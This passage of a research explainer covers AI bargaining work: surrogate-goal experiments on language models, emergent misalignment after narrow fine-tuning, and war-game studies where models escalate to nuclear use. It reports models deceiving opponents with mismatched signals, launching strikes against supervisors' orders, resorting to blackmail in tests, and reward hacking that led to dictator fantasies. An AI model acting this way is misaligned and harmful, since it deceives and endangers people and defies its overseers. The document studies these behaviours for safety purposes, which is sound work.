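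DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, provided the agent can act this way and prove it to others, which he considers big assumptions. For example, Kokotajlo's two AI systems might avoid their war if it happened only because neither had thought of the other's standard of fairness. The more basic problem is that two updateless agents will both avoid acting on what they know about the other's demands, because that knowledge would weaken their bargaining positions. They are then back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, where each relies on its initial guess about whether the other will swerve. If each initially put the chance of the other locking in 60 at 10%, both lock in 60, and neither relents when its guess turns out to be wrong.

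They might escape if each knew that the other reasoned exactly as it did, since each could then treat its own choice as determining the other's. DiGiovanni answers that two agents can follow the same decision theory and still describe the problem differently or pay attention to different evidence. He also sees no clear reason why AI systems should all end up with the same bargaining procedure. The best procedure depends on whom a system bargains with, and different systems may have met different counterparts.

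Kokotajlo goes further and treats updatelessness as part of the race, because becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Agents therefore have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible. An AI system taught that updatelessness removes the need to commit early might rush to become updateless.

DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, because extreme demands are riskier than fair ones, which more counterparts will accept. But he thinks we shouldn't be confident that every AI system will see it that way, since some may have values that make the losses from war seem small compared with what they could win.

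### Locking out safe Pareto improvements

Even if a hasty commitment doesn't immediately cause a war, it may cause *lock-out*, meaning that it removes the ability or the incentive to use an SPI later. DiGiovanni's agenda treats the two kinds of loss separately.

Incentive lock-out occurs when everybody could still use an SPI but somebody no longer wants to. A developer could cause it by committing its AI system to demand more from any counterpart that agrees to the SPI. DiGiovanni thinks it might be harder to give both sides a reason to agree when one commits before the other. If so, a system that waited too long could lose its chance to use an SPI. The same could happen if surrogate goals work only when adopted before any other bargaining commitment.

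This complicates any advice to slow down. An AI system that puts off every commitment might avoid the 60% clash but lose the chance to use a surrogate goal. One that hurries to adopt a surrogate goal could also make mistakes. The safest course may be to commit early to ways of softening conflict and wait before committing to particular demands, but that depends on open questions about which SPIs work in which order.

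Implementation lock-out occurs when an early AI system or its developers prevent later systems from using an SPI at all. In DiGiovanni's example, developers who have never thought about surrogate goals forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval, to keep it under control. Then a war between AI systems wipes out humanity. The system can no longer get approval, so it can't adopt a surrogate goal, and whatever it still cares about remains exposed to threats.

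DiGiovanni suggests an exception for cases where the change is a surrogate goal and the system can't possibly consult humans. He believes this would add very little risk of misalignment. Developers might still hesitate, because the system itself would have to judge whether a change counts as a surrogate goal and whether anybody is left to ask. The exception also wouldn't help if humans were alive but too slow to approve the change before a threatener acted.

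Because the ban is about values, it might still allow an AI system to concede to surrogate threats as though it had a surrogate goal. But the system would have to convince threateners that it would concede, and they may find a change of values easier to verify.

Early choices could have lasting effects even without an explicit rule. DiGiovanni asks whether early AI systems' views on decision theory could affect whether later systems want to use SPIs. He doesn't expect such views to correct themselves if they are mistaken. He hopes to hand some of these questions to AI research assistants once they can reason well enough about them.

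### Evaluations and their side effects

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models already make choices that could cause lock-out. Its agenda lists several kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Endorsing a risky commitment | Recommending an irreversible demand without considering safer alternatives |
| Failing to suggest an SPI | Overlooking one in a situation where it would clearly help |
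| Misunderstanding SPIs | Giving a wrong answer about whether a proposal is an SPI |
| Reasoning badly | Rejecting an SPI because of confusion about the other side's incentives |
| Overconfidence | Treating a question that experts dispute as settled |
| Failing to deliberate | Making a high-stakes decision without using the time available to look into SPIs |

Endorsing a risky commitment counts even if the user asked for it. DiGiovanni plans to start with ordinary conversations, then have AI agents negotiate through subagents, and then use more elaborate simulated environments. He also wants to test whether simple measures improve the results, such as having a model read good material on SPIs before it answers.

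He expects clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and he is unsure how much the results will reveal about future AI systems. Recommending a reckless demand in a test also doesn't commit a model to anything. The evaluations could still give safety teams at AI companies specific mistakes to correct. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the researchers later wrote a guide to this work that sets out a workflow and roughly describes which mistakes are unambiguously bad.

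The centre also plans to write a pitch for technical staff at AI companies who make decisions about training, deployment and commitments. It would use examples from the evaluations to show how current practices might close off SPIs, and recommend easy ways to avoid this. DiGiovanni says the centre is not trying to push for demanding or far-reaching changes at this stage. He also hopes to compile a checklist of warning signs for developers and AI systems, but acknowledges that a checklist may be badly suited to broad pressures such as commitment races. If most of the danger comes from those pressures, the plan could prevent some mistakes but have little effect on the race itself.

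DiGiovanni has since published plans for the agenda's work in 2027. He says they are the likely focus but wouldn't be surprised if priorities changed, and he intends to keep asking experts for feedback.

His agenda also warns that attempts to prevent lock-out could have "large and negative off-target effects". Partly for this reason, he wants to correct narrow mistakes in reasoning and leave broad patterns of bargaining behavior alone. Suppose a company trains its model never to make an irreversible commitment before examining the alternatives. The model might stop recommending reckless demands. But if it also learns to examine its counterparts' demands, and they find out, they have the same reason to demand more that Alice had with Bob.

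The research tools raise a similar concern. The centre is developing a benchmark to find out which parts of SPI research it can trust AI systems to do. For now it plans to use the benchmark only internally, because a company that trained models on it might improve their conceptual reasoning in general, including for purposes unrelated to making conflict less harmful.

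## What happened when surrogate goals were built into language models?

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat to spend the same amount on hurting the user, so that threateners would lose nothing by threatening to burn the money instead.

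The researchers built 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the user. GPT-4 wrote the drafts, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, who owns a restaurant, to buy an overpriced listing in its online directory. Each scenario has three versions:

| Version | What the threatener will do if the user refuses |
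|---|---|
| Default threat | Spend money on harming the user, for instance by spreading rumours about David's restaurant |
| Surrogate threat | Burn the same amount of its own money |
| Pointless threat | Spend the same amount on something nobody cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas |

The pointless threats test whether a model gives in to anything phrased as a threat. In early trials, even strong models without a surrogate goal often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to default ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that this comes from the models' training text, because if someone in a story threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread, the target probably has a reason to fear it.

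Other models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the experiment trivial, since a model that refuses everything already treats both threats alike. The researchers therefore gave the models long instructions with examples of threats to take seriously (a kidnapper holding a child) and threats to ignore (a customer who wants $10,000 off a car and threatens a bad review). The experiment can still test whether a model responds to two threats equally often, but it provides little evidence of how often AI agents would give in without such instructions.

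### Four ways to give a model a surrogate goal

The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals, told the model to treat $1,000 burned as the same as $1,000 spent on harming the user, and gave examples of what does and doesn't count as a surrogate threat.

The second method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples. The researchers recorded how a model responded to each default threat, then trained GPT-3.5 to give the same responses to the matching surrogate threat. They used 69 scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing. They also trained the model to keep its old responses to default threats and to refuse pointless ones. Fine-tuning worked better with examples from GPT-3.5 itself than with examples from the more capable GPT-4.

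The third method needs no training. It splits the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation:

1. The model checks whether the scenario contains a threat by somebody to burn their own money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario with the threat that would otherwise have been made. ScamCo now threatens to spread rumours.
3. The model decides how to respond to the rewritten scenario.

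In the last step, the model's input doesn't mention burned money or surrogate goals, so the model can't refuse on the grounds that the threat is harmless. If the first two steps worked perfectly, the model would give in to both kinds of threat equally often.

The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting, using 71 scenarios for training and 30 for testing.

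### Measuring whether the responses match

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat. For each scenario, they calculated the difference between how often the model gave in to the default threat before the change and how often it gave in to the surrogate threat afterward. They then squared these differences and averaged them over all scenarios. If a model gave in to a default threat 80% of the time and to the surrogate threat 70% of the time, that scenario would contribute 0.1², or 0.01, to the average.

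Two samples of 20 can differ by chance alone. If a model gives in to each threat half the time on average, the squared difference between the two sample rates will average 0.025, as if there were a real gap of 16 percentage points. The researchers estimated this noise and subtracted it, so their estimates can be slightly negative, which means they found no sign of a difference.

Fine-tuning matched the responses best, followed closely by the three-step method. The simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to default threats essentially unchanged, while the simple prompt changed them considerably.

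The two best methods are hard to compare directly because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which struggled with the three-step method. It refused to rewrite so many of the threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable responses. The evidence that the plain three-step method works therefore comes mainly from other models.

It is also unclear how good a match has to be. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that a true average of 0.001 would correspond to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. In the earlier example of the business owner and his rival, with a gap of just one point, the rival would switch to the surrogate threat only if it cost her less than half as much as the default one. With a gap of 3 points, she would go on threatening to run hostile advertisements even if burning money cost her nothing.

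Squaring also removes the direction of the gaps. A model that gives in too often by 3 points in half the scenarios and too rarely by 3 points in the rest gets the same score as one that gives in too rarely by 3 points in all of them. A threatener who can't tell the scenarios apart would have no reason to prefer either kind of threat against the first model, but would avoid surrogate threats against the second. The average can hide a single large failure, since a gap of 32 points in one scenario and perfect matches in 100 others would also score about 0.001.

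Even the simple average gap would be hard to measure precisely enough. If a model had an 80% chance of giving in to any threat, chance alone would produce a gap of at least one percentage point in about four in ten experiments with 2,020 samples of each kind. A real threatener might not measure the agent's responses that precisely either, but one that bargains with thousands of copies of the same agent could.

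### Side effects

An agent that tries to stop money from burning might waste its owner's resources. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an agent that campaigns against art installations in which people burn banknotes to protest capitalism. To test for this, they generated 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. The fire would be accidental in 950 of them and planned in the other 266. They measured how much each method changed the model's probability of acting to save the money.

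| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Shift when money might burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | Much worse | Over 10 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | A bit over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5, depending on the model |

The fine-tuned models in the last column also received the simple prompt. The researchers consider a shift of over 10 points unacceptable in most circumstances. The three-step method does best because a model that correctly finds no surrogate threat in the first step answers the original question as if it had no surrogate goal.

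Fine-tuning and the three-step method also generally did not make models more likely to give in to pointless threats, and had little or no effect on their scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently mostly because the model refused more questions, but it did not have this effect on GPT-4.

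These results favour the three-step method, but even a shift of a few points could be expensive if a rival kept putting money at risk to drain the owner's budget. The experiment didn't include such a rival.

### What the experiment left out

No threatener took part in the experiment. The researchers wrote the threats in advance and recorded how the models responded, so the results can't show whether threateners would switch to surrogate threats. They also can't show whether threateners would make more threats or find ways to exploit the agent, which are the main ways a surrogate goal could backfire. The researchers didn't give threateners a positive reason to switch, though they say adding one would be easy.

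The three-step method could create a new opportunity for extortion. In the test scenarios, it is usually clear what the threatener would otherwise have done. David knows, for example, roughly what it would cost ScamCo to spread rumours about him. But suppose a stranger with no way of hurting David threatens to burn $10,000. In the second step, the model is instructed to replace this with a more intuitive threat that costs the same amount. It might invent a smear campaign that the stranger could never have run, and then give in to it. To prevent this, the model would have to judge whether the threatener had any believable default threat, which the scenarios don't test.

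A threatener could also make the threat hard to detect. The researchers built in options for subtle wording and for threateners who argue that burned money should matter to the target, but their reported results use neither. Baumann's original proposal also raised the possibility that a threatener might threaten both goals at once to apply as much pressure as possible. ScamCo could threaten to spread rumours and burn money too. The surrogate goal would then fail to protect David's restaurant and would give ScamCo another way to pressure him.

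In each scenario, both threats cost the threatener the same, which is hard to arrange in practice because of private information. Oesterheld and colleagues also note that if the target of hostile advertisements can run positive ones in reply, it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. They add that a default threat might draw in a third party who would ignore burned money. For such cases, they suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent using each kind of threat. This would test for backfire better than comparing how often agents give in, because it would include any tricks the other agents discovered.

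The models are old too. The researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024, and the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they name date from November 2023. Newer models might be better at recognising surrogate threats and rewriting them. They might also be better at noticing that a threat is harmless, which would make the simple prompt less reliable if they refused for that reason.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research list, which runs through 2026, doesn't include a replication. The closest follow-up on the list is DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), a guide to testing models written for the center's agenda, but it doesn't test whether a model can reliably act on a surrogate goal.

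### Could training a model to bargain change how it behaves elsewhere?

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it may also affect behavior outside bargaining. In the best-known example, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, *Nature*, 2026). According to Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned model suggested, for instance, that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

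The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions researchers ask. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the 20% figure comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on a broader set of 48 chosen in advance. Betley and colleagues report higher rates in some models, up to 50%.

One explanation is that a model learns from its training examples what kind of author to imitate. If the examples repeatedly contain dangerous code with no warning, the model may learn to imitate a malicious author, including on other subjects. The persona paper supports a version of this. Removing a particular pattern from the model's internal activity throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same pattern to a model that had never had the harmful training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

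Surrogate-goal training doesn't involve malicious code, but training on harmless examples can also make a model misaligned. A 2025 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page describes training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained the same model to exploit flaws in the grading of harmless tasks such as writing poetry, and it then wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator.

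Surrogate-goal training shows a model examples of an agent giving up its user's money because somebody threatens to burn their own money. Without an explanation, the model might infer that the agent is foolish or doesn't care about its user. Two of the three main versions of the fine-tuning gave no explanation. They paired a threat to burn money with reasoning written in response to a different threat, and Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that this trains the model to give somewhat unnatural responses. No experiment shows that such training causes emergent misalignment, but the examples are odd enough to justify checking.

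An explanation might help. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found that the broad misalignment did not appear when the flawed code was presented as material for a computer security class. The remaining main version of the surrogate-goal training included an explanation in both training and testing. That may be the safer design, but it could make the behavior depend on the explanation. Related research listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk found that when a training prompt asks for a trait, the model shows much less of that trait once the prompt is removed. If an owner removed the explanation to save space, the agent might no longer give in to surrogate threats.

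Oesterheld and colleagues checked for changes in alignment. They used 654 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and found lower scores only with the simple prompt and only for a few models. They also asked models whether they agreed with statements expressing various personalities and goals. Fine-tuning had little or no effect on the answers.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the statements are a weak test for emergent misalignment. The researchers began with 100 statements on each of 22 themes and kept only those that every combination of model and method answered, which left 197 out of 2,200. Of these, 45 were about deferring to experts, while 11 were about psychopathy, nine about Machiavellianism and five about wanting powerful positions. None of the statements about acquiring wealth remained. Models may also have been most likely to refuse the statements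 that would have revealed the most about misalignment.

A model can also disagree with a psychopathic statement and still give dangerous advice in response to an open question. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in free-form answers, but the surrogate-goal experiment included no comparable test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions, so a narrow set of questions can miss it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways. It proposes measuring eight kinds of behavior separately and comparing each result with that of a model trained on similar but benign examples.

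A version of that test for surrogate goals could train one model to treat burned money as a real threat and another on the same scenarios without the surrogate goal. Researchers could then compare how the two models negotiate when nobody makes a threat, whether they make threats themselves, and how they answer questions unrelated to bargaining. More capable models would be worth using, because the original emergent misalignment experiments found the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, while the surrogate-goal researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5.

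Developers can avoid this risk for now by using the plain three-step method, which doesn't train the model. But a threatener then has to trust that the owner is running all three steps, and an owner can remove a step much more easily than retrain a model.

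## Do current AI systems escalate conflicts, and could bargaining research change how they do?

When Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals, they gave the models ready-made threats and told them which ones to take seriously. Other researchers have let language models control both sides of a conflict and decide how far to escalate it.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each make military and foreign-policy decisions for an invented country. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated significantly at first. They chose peaceful actions more often than hostile ones, but most occasionally did something violent or used nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025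 with 12 newer models. Models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't reduce the risk.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who works on defence studies at King's College London, ran a more elaborate test called Project Kahn (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

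Both sides moved at the same time. In each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. It had 30 possible actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
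|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or beyond | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Battlefield nuclear use or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of all-out nuclear attack or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

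Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, starting with a symbolic gesture of restraint, but no model ever chose one. When models de-escalated, they did so only by becoming less violent. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in 6.9% of all choices.

Reports of the study differ on what happened in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) mentions nuclear threats, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) mentions nuclear use. Payne reports that each side signalled nuclear action in 95% of games and that at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95%. But his figure for use seems to include some threats, since a threat to destroy cities ranks higher on his scale than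 a limited strike. He mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if none of those games later involved nuclear use, 17 of the 21 games did.

### What the models wrote about credibility and deception

Payne's models often wrote about commitment and reputation in terms similar to Schelling's. In one game, Claude described the two sides as caught in an extremely dangerous spiral, then ordered several nuclear strikes. It explained that if it backed down, rivals everywhere would learn that "sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". In another game, Gemini wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait."

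Claude's actions matched its signals in 72% of turns, GPT-5.2's in 75% and Gemini's in 50%. Payne thinks Claude built trust at low stakes and exploited it later. Claude's mild actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but 60% to 70% of its more extreme actions went beyond them. Grouping turns by how extreme the action was exaggerates this pattern, because an unusually extreme action is likely to exceed any signal. Across all turns, Claude went beyond its signal 18% of the time and fell short of it 10% of the time.

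Payne calls the deception spontaneous, but he had asked the models to choose a signal and an action separately and to explain any gap between their forecast and their action. He also had them rate their opponent's credibility every turn, so it is unsurprising that they wrote about credibility. How they used the opportunity to deceive is still informative. Gemini's remark about unpredictability may not reveal much about Gemini either, because Payne had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures.

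Two of his conclusions bear directly on bargaining research. One is that threats provoked more escalation than compliance. After a nuclear action, including a threat, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. But to tell whether threats backfired, we would need to compare that rate with how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had taken a nuclear action.

The other is that conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. If so, better tools for making credible commitments could be dangerous. But Payne's evidence comes mainly from the three games in which models played copies of themselves. The two Claudes trusted each other's signals, and their game ended in seven turns. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. What each side was committed to doing probably mattered more than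 how credible it was.

### How far the set-up pushed the models

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. Each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game, regardless of how many people had died. A side that made a concession therefore usually lost territory. Threatening to destroy cities also gained relatively little territory until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave models a reason to use one.

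The scenarios added to the pressure. In one, Payne told the models that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, he told them that backing down would cost them their allies. A model that fires nuclear weapons under these instructions may just be playing the game well.

The set-up doesn't fully explain the escalation, since the models behaved differently under the same rules. In the scenario about allies, Claude and Gemini escalated until one of them threatened an all-out nuclear attack, while GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself stayed at nuclear signalling.

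GPT-5.2's behavior also changed a lot between scenarios. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with a deadline. The median of its most extreme actions rose from deploying nuclear weapons near the front to the level of threatening all-out attack. Payne concludes that a model can look restrained in one test and be dangerous in another. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, and the games with deadlines included the one that called for nuclear action.

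*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put much less pressure on eight models, again including GPT-5.2. It described a crisis, with no opponent and no score, and asked each model to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in only 1.9% of its answers.

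This is far below Payne's 95%, partly because he counted games rather than decisions. His games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice independently had a 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from Payne's rules and scenarios, the presence of an opponent, and differences between the models.

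Neither experiment shows whether people would have done better. Jensen and colleagues mention a simulated US-China conflict, without nuclear options, in which models' answers could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts.

### Small changes in wording

When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. Seven models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

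Even the language a model reasons in can affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) scripted nine rounds of a worsening conflict between two invented countries and let the model decide only the tenth, as adviser to the one country with nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

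In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play 3,604 games about American pressure to acquire Greenland, and varied how the prompt described the dispute. The models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. All eight became more aggressive when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. When the prompt emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, escalation fell almost to its normal level, at least in the English-language games. The paper is a draft, and Adl and Williams ran out of money before completing the full simulation. But the result matters here because papers about AI bargaining also present coercion as something to expect.

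### Models that make threats in negotiations

Models have also made threats outside war games. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites tests from 2025 in which models resorted to blackmail in hypothetical settings. In the paper's own experiment on negotiating a meeting time, agents told to use threats gained little overall because talks more often ended without a deal. Since the agents were following instructions, this is evidence about how well threats work, not about how often models would choose to make them.

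### Do strategic lessons make models more cooperative?

To find out whether bargaining research could change how models behave, researchers have to vary what the models know or can do and keep the dispute the same. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, did this in a simple game. In each round, two models chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The best result for a model was to attack while the other did nothing, and the worst was to do nothing while the other attacked. Both preferred peace to attacking each other. Four models played 80 games in each version:

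| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know how many rounds there are | 65% |
| Same, but the players can send each other messages | 42.5% |
| Same as the first, but with three players | 81.3% |
| Same as the first, but the players know there are ten rounds | 100% |

In the games with a known end, the models' explanations followed a textbook argument. Both sides should attack in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. That leaves nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the first. This reasoning led to war every time. The payoffs gave good reason to attack, but the models seem to have followed the argument without finding a way around its conclusion.

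Models attacked less when they could send messages, even though the messages weren't binding. This effect must have come mostly before they had read anything from their opponent, because messages became visible only in the next round, and nearly all the wars in both two-player versions without a known end began in the first round. The models may have attacked less because they expected to be able to talk, or because the mention of messages made the game sound friendlier.

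*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of strategic advice. Groups of four models played a game in which each could contribute to a common pot and could also pay to punish the others. The pot grew before everyone shared it. Some groups first played a series of simpler games, many of which rewarded betrayal. After each one, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson based on what had happened, and the players read it before the next game.

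| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Earlier games and strategic lessons | 153.6 |
| Same games, with neutral remarks instead of lessons | 251.1 |

With the lessons, the players earned 27% less than they would have without any preparation. Players who read the neutral remarks, such as "Consider your options carefully", did better than either of the other groups, so the earlier games alone don't explain the loss.

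Madmoun and Lahlou blame what they call learned pessimism. For instance, one model concluded from earlier games that mutual betrayal was inevitable and that it should betray the others from the first round. Madmoun and Lahlou found this kind of reasoning in 62% of the explanations they examined from players who had read the strategic lessons, and in fewer than 5% from players who had read neutral remarks. The lessons were accurate enough about short games that reward betrayal, but the final game was longer and allowed punishment.

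It is less clear that the lessons made the models less cooperative. Madmoun and Lahlou report a cooperation rate of zero both for players given strategic lessons and for players given neutral remarks, so the difference in payoffs may have come from something else, such as how often the players punished each other. The experiment also used only 30 groups for each kind of preparation, and Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that starting with games that reward cooperation might have had a different effect.

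Communication didn't always help in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiments either. In a game where everyone gains if all four players cooperate but a lone cooperator loses, letting four different models send one word each raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In the game with the common pot, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128. They report that other players exploited and punished those who had announced that they would cooperate. When the researchers made contributions more valuable to the group, messages raised both contributions and payoffs.

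### Would material on safe Pareto improvements help?

None of these experiments gave models material about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), so they provide only indirect evidence about its effects.

On a hopeful view, models escalate partly because they don't see another way to stand firm. Claude recognised it was in a dangerous spiral but thought backing down would ruin its reputation. An SPI is designed for a party in that position. Two models that both refuse to concede could keep their demands and honour the result of a simulated war. Models that never concede could therefore benefit more from SPIs than models that usually settle.

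The worry is that models will learn mainly that threats and commitments work. Escalation won games for Claude in Payne's simulation, where it beat the other models in all six of its games without a deadline. Training a model to win that game would probably make it more aggressive. Material about SPIs doesn't recommend aggression, but it has to explain extortion, incompatible demands and the advantage of committing first. It could still make models behave worse, just as players did worse after reading Claude Opus 4.1's lessons even though the lessons didn't recommend harming the group.

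Models might also misapply SPIs they understand. The proof for the Demand Game assumes that delegates play the same way whatever the scale of the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) casts doubt on this for language models. In 12,000 pairings, changing only the scale of the payoffs changed how often models cooperated, and the effect depended on the model and the language. The token game for Chicken halves the differences between payoffs. If a model dares more often when less is at stake, its opponent could end up worse off than without the token game.

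The evidence so far weakly suggests that short summaries of strategic lessons make models more likely to escalate conflicts, and that giving models a way to communicate makes them less likely to. SPI material combines strategic lessons with a way to settle disputes, so its effect may depend as much on how it is presented as on whether the theory is right. A page that begins with a worked example of a settlement could affect a model differently from one that begins with extortion, even if both are accurate.

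### A test with and without SPI material

An experiment could compare how models handle the same crises with and without SPI material. DiGiovanni names Project Kahn as one possible setting for the Center on Long-Term Risk's planned evaluations, but it would need changes. Nuclear use already occurs in nearly every game, so the material could hardly make it more common. The models also need a way to state demands, and the rules shouldn't give a model territory simply for escalating.

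Suppose two models are dividing 100 units of territory. Each states a demand, and either may threaten an attack. If the demands add up to more than 100, both sides can still back down, and if they don't, they fight. In half of the games, they can agree beforehand to let a simulated war decide the outcome instead. Before each game, the models read either nothing or one of three equally long texts: one on an unrelated topic, one on commitments and brinkmanship, or one on SPIs. The unrelated text matters because neutral remarks alone were followed by higher payoffs in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment.

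The researchers would then make several comparisons:

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| SPI text or unrelated text | Whether the ideas matter, or just having more to read |
| SPI text or brinkmanship text | Whether the effect is specific to SPIs or comes from strategic material in general |
| Simulated war available or not | Whether a softer form of conflict makes models bolder |
| Opponent agrees to the simulation or refuses | Whether the model demands more from those who join |
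| Model knows beforehand that its opponent will refuse, or expects it to agree | Whether the model demands more because it expects an SPI |

The last two comparisons test participation independence and foreknowledge independence. A real opponent would struggle to check the second, but an experimenter can run the same model many times with each belief and compare the average demands.

The researchers should count threats made, threats carried out and real attacks separately. Suppose that models without SPI material make 40 threats in 100 games and carry out eight, all of them real attacks. With the material, they make 60 threats and carry out 18, but 14 of those are only simulated. Researchers who counted only threats would conclude that the material had backfired, although real attacks had fallen from eight to four. If only nine of the 18 were simulated, real attacks would have risen to nine.

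Higher demands would be a warning sign even if real attacks fell, because the model might later face opponents that don't use SPIs. If demands stayed the same and real attacks fell, the material would be working as intended. If models with the SPI text and models with the brinkmanship text both became bolder, that would suggest they had learned mainly about threats.

This would take about 3,000 games. If 65% of crises normally end in war, as in Chupilkin's basic game, researchers would need about 370 games per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 55%. There would be eight conditions, because each of the four kinds of reading material would be tested with and without the simulated war. The total is fewer games than Adl and Williams ran, but far more than Payne's 21. The researchers should also vary the wording, the language and the scale of the payoffs, and include models from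 several developers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. According to its title, models differ in how they cooperate, so results from one model may not apply to others.

Bargaining research could also affect models through training. DiGiovanni mentions that AI companies could put good material on SPIs into their training data. Madmoun and Lahlou put texts in the prompt without retraining their models, so their results may not carry over to training. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with models trained on each text, and also check for changes outside bargaining, such as emergent misalignment.

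## Does publishing work on threats help people or AI systems make them?

People looking for ways to pressure others might misuse published work on AI threats, and so might AI models trained on it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) used the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

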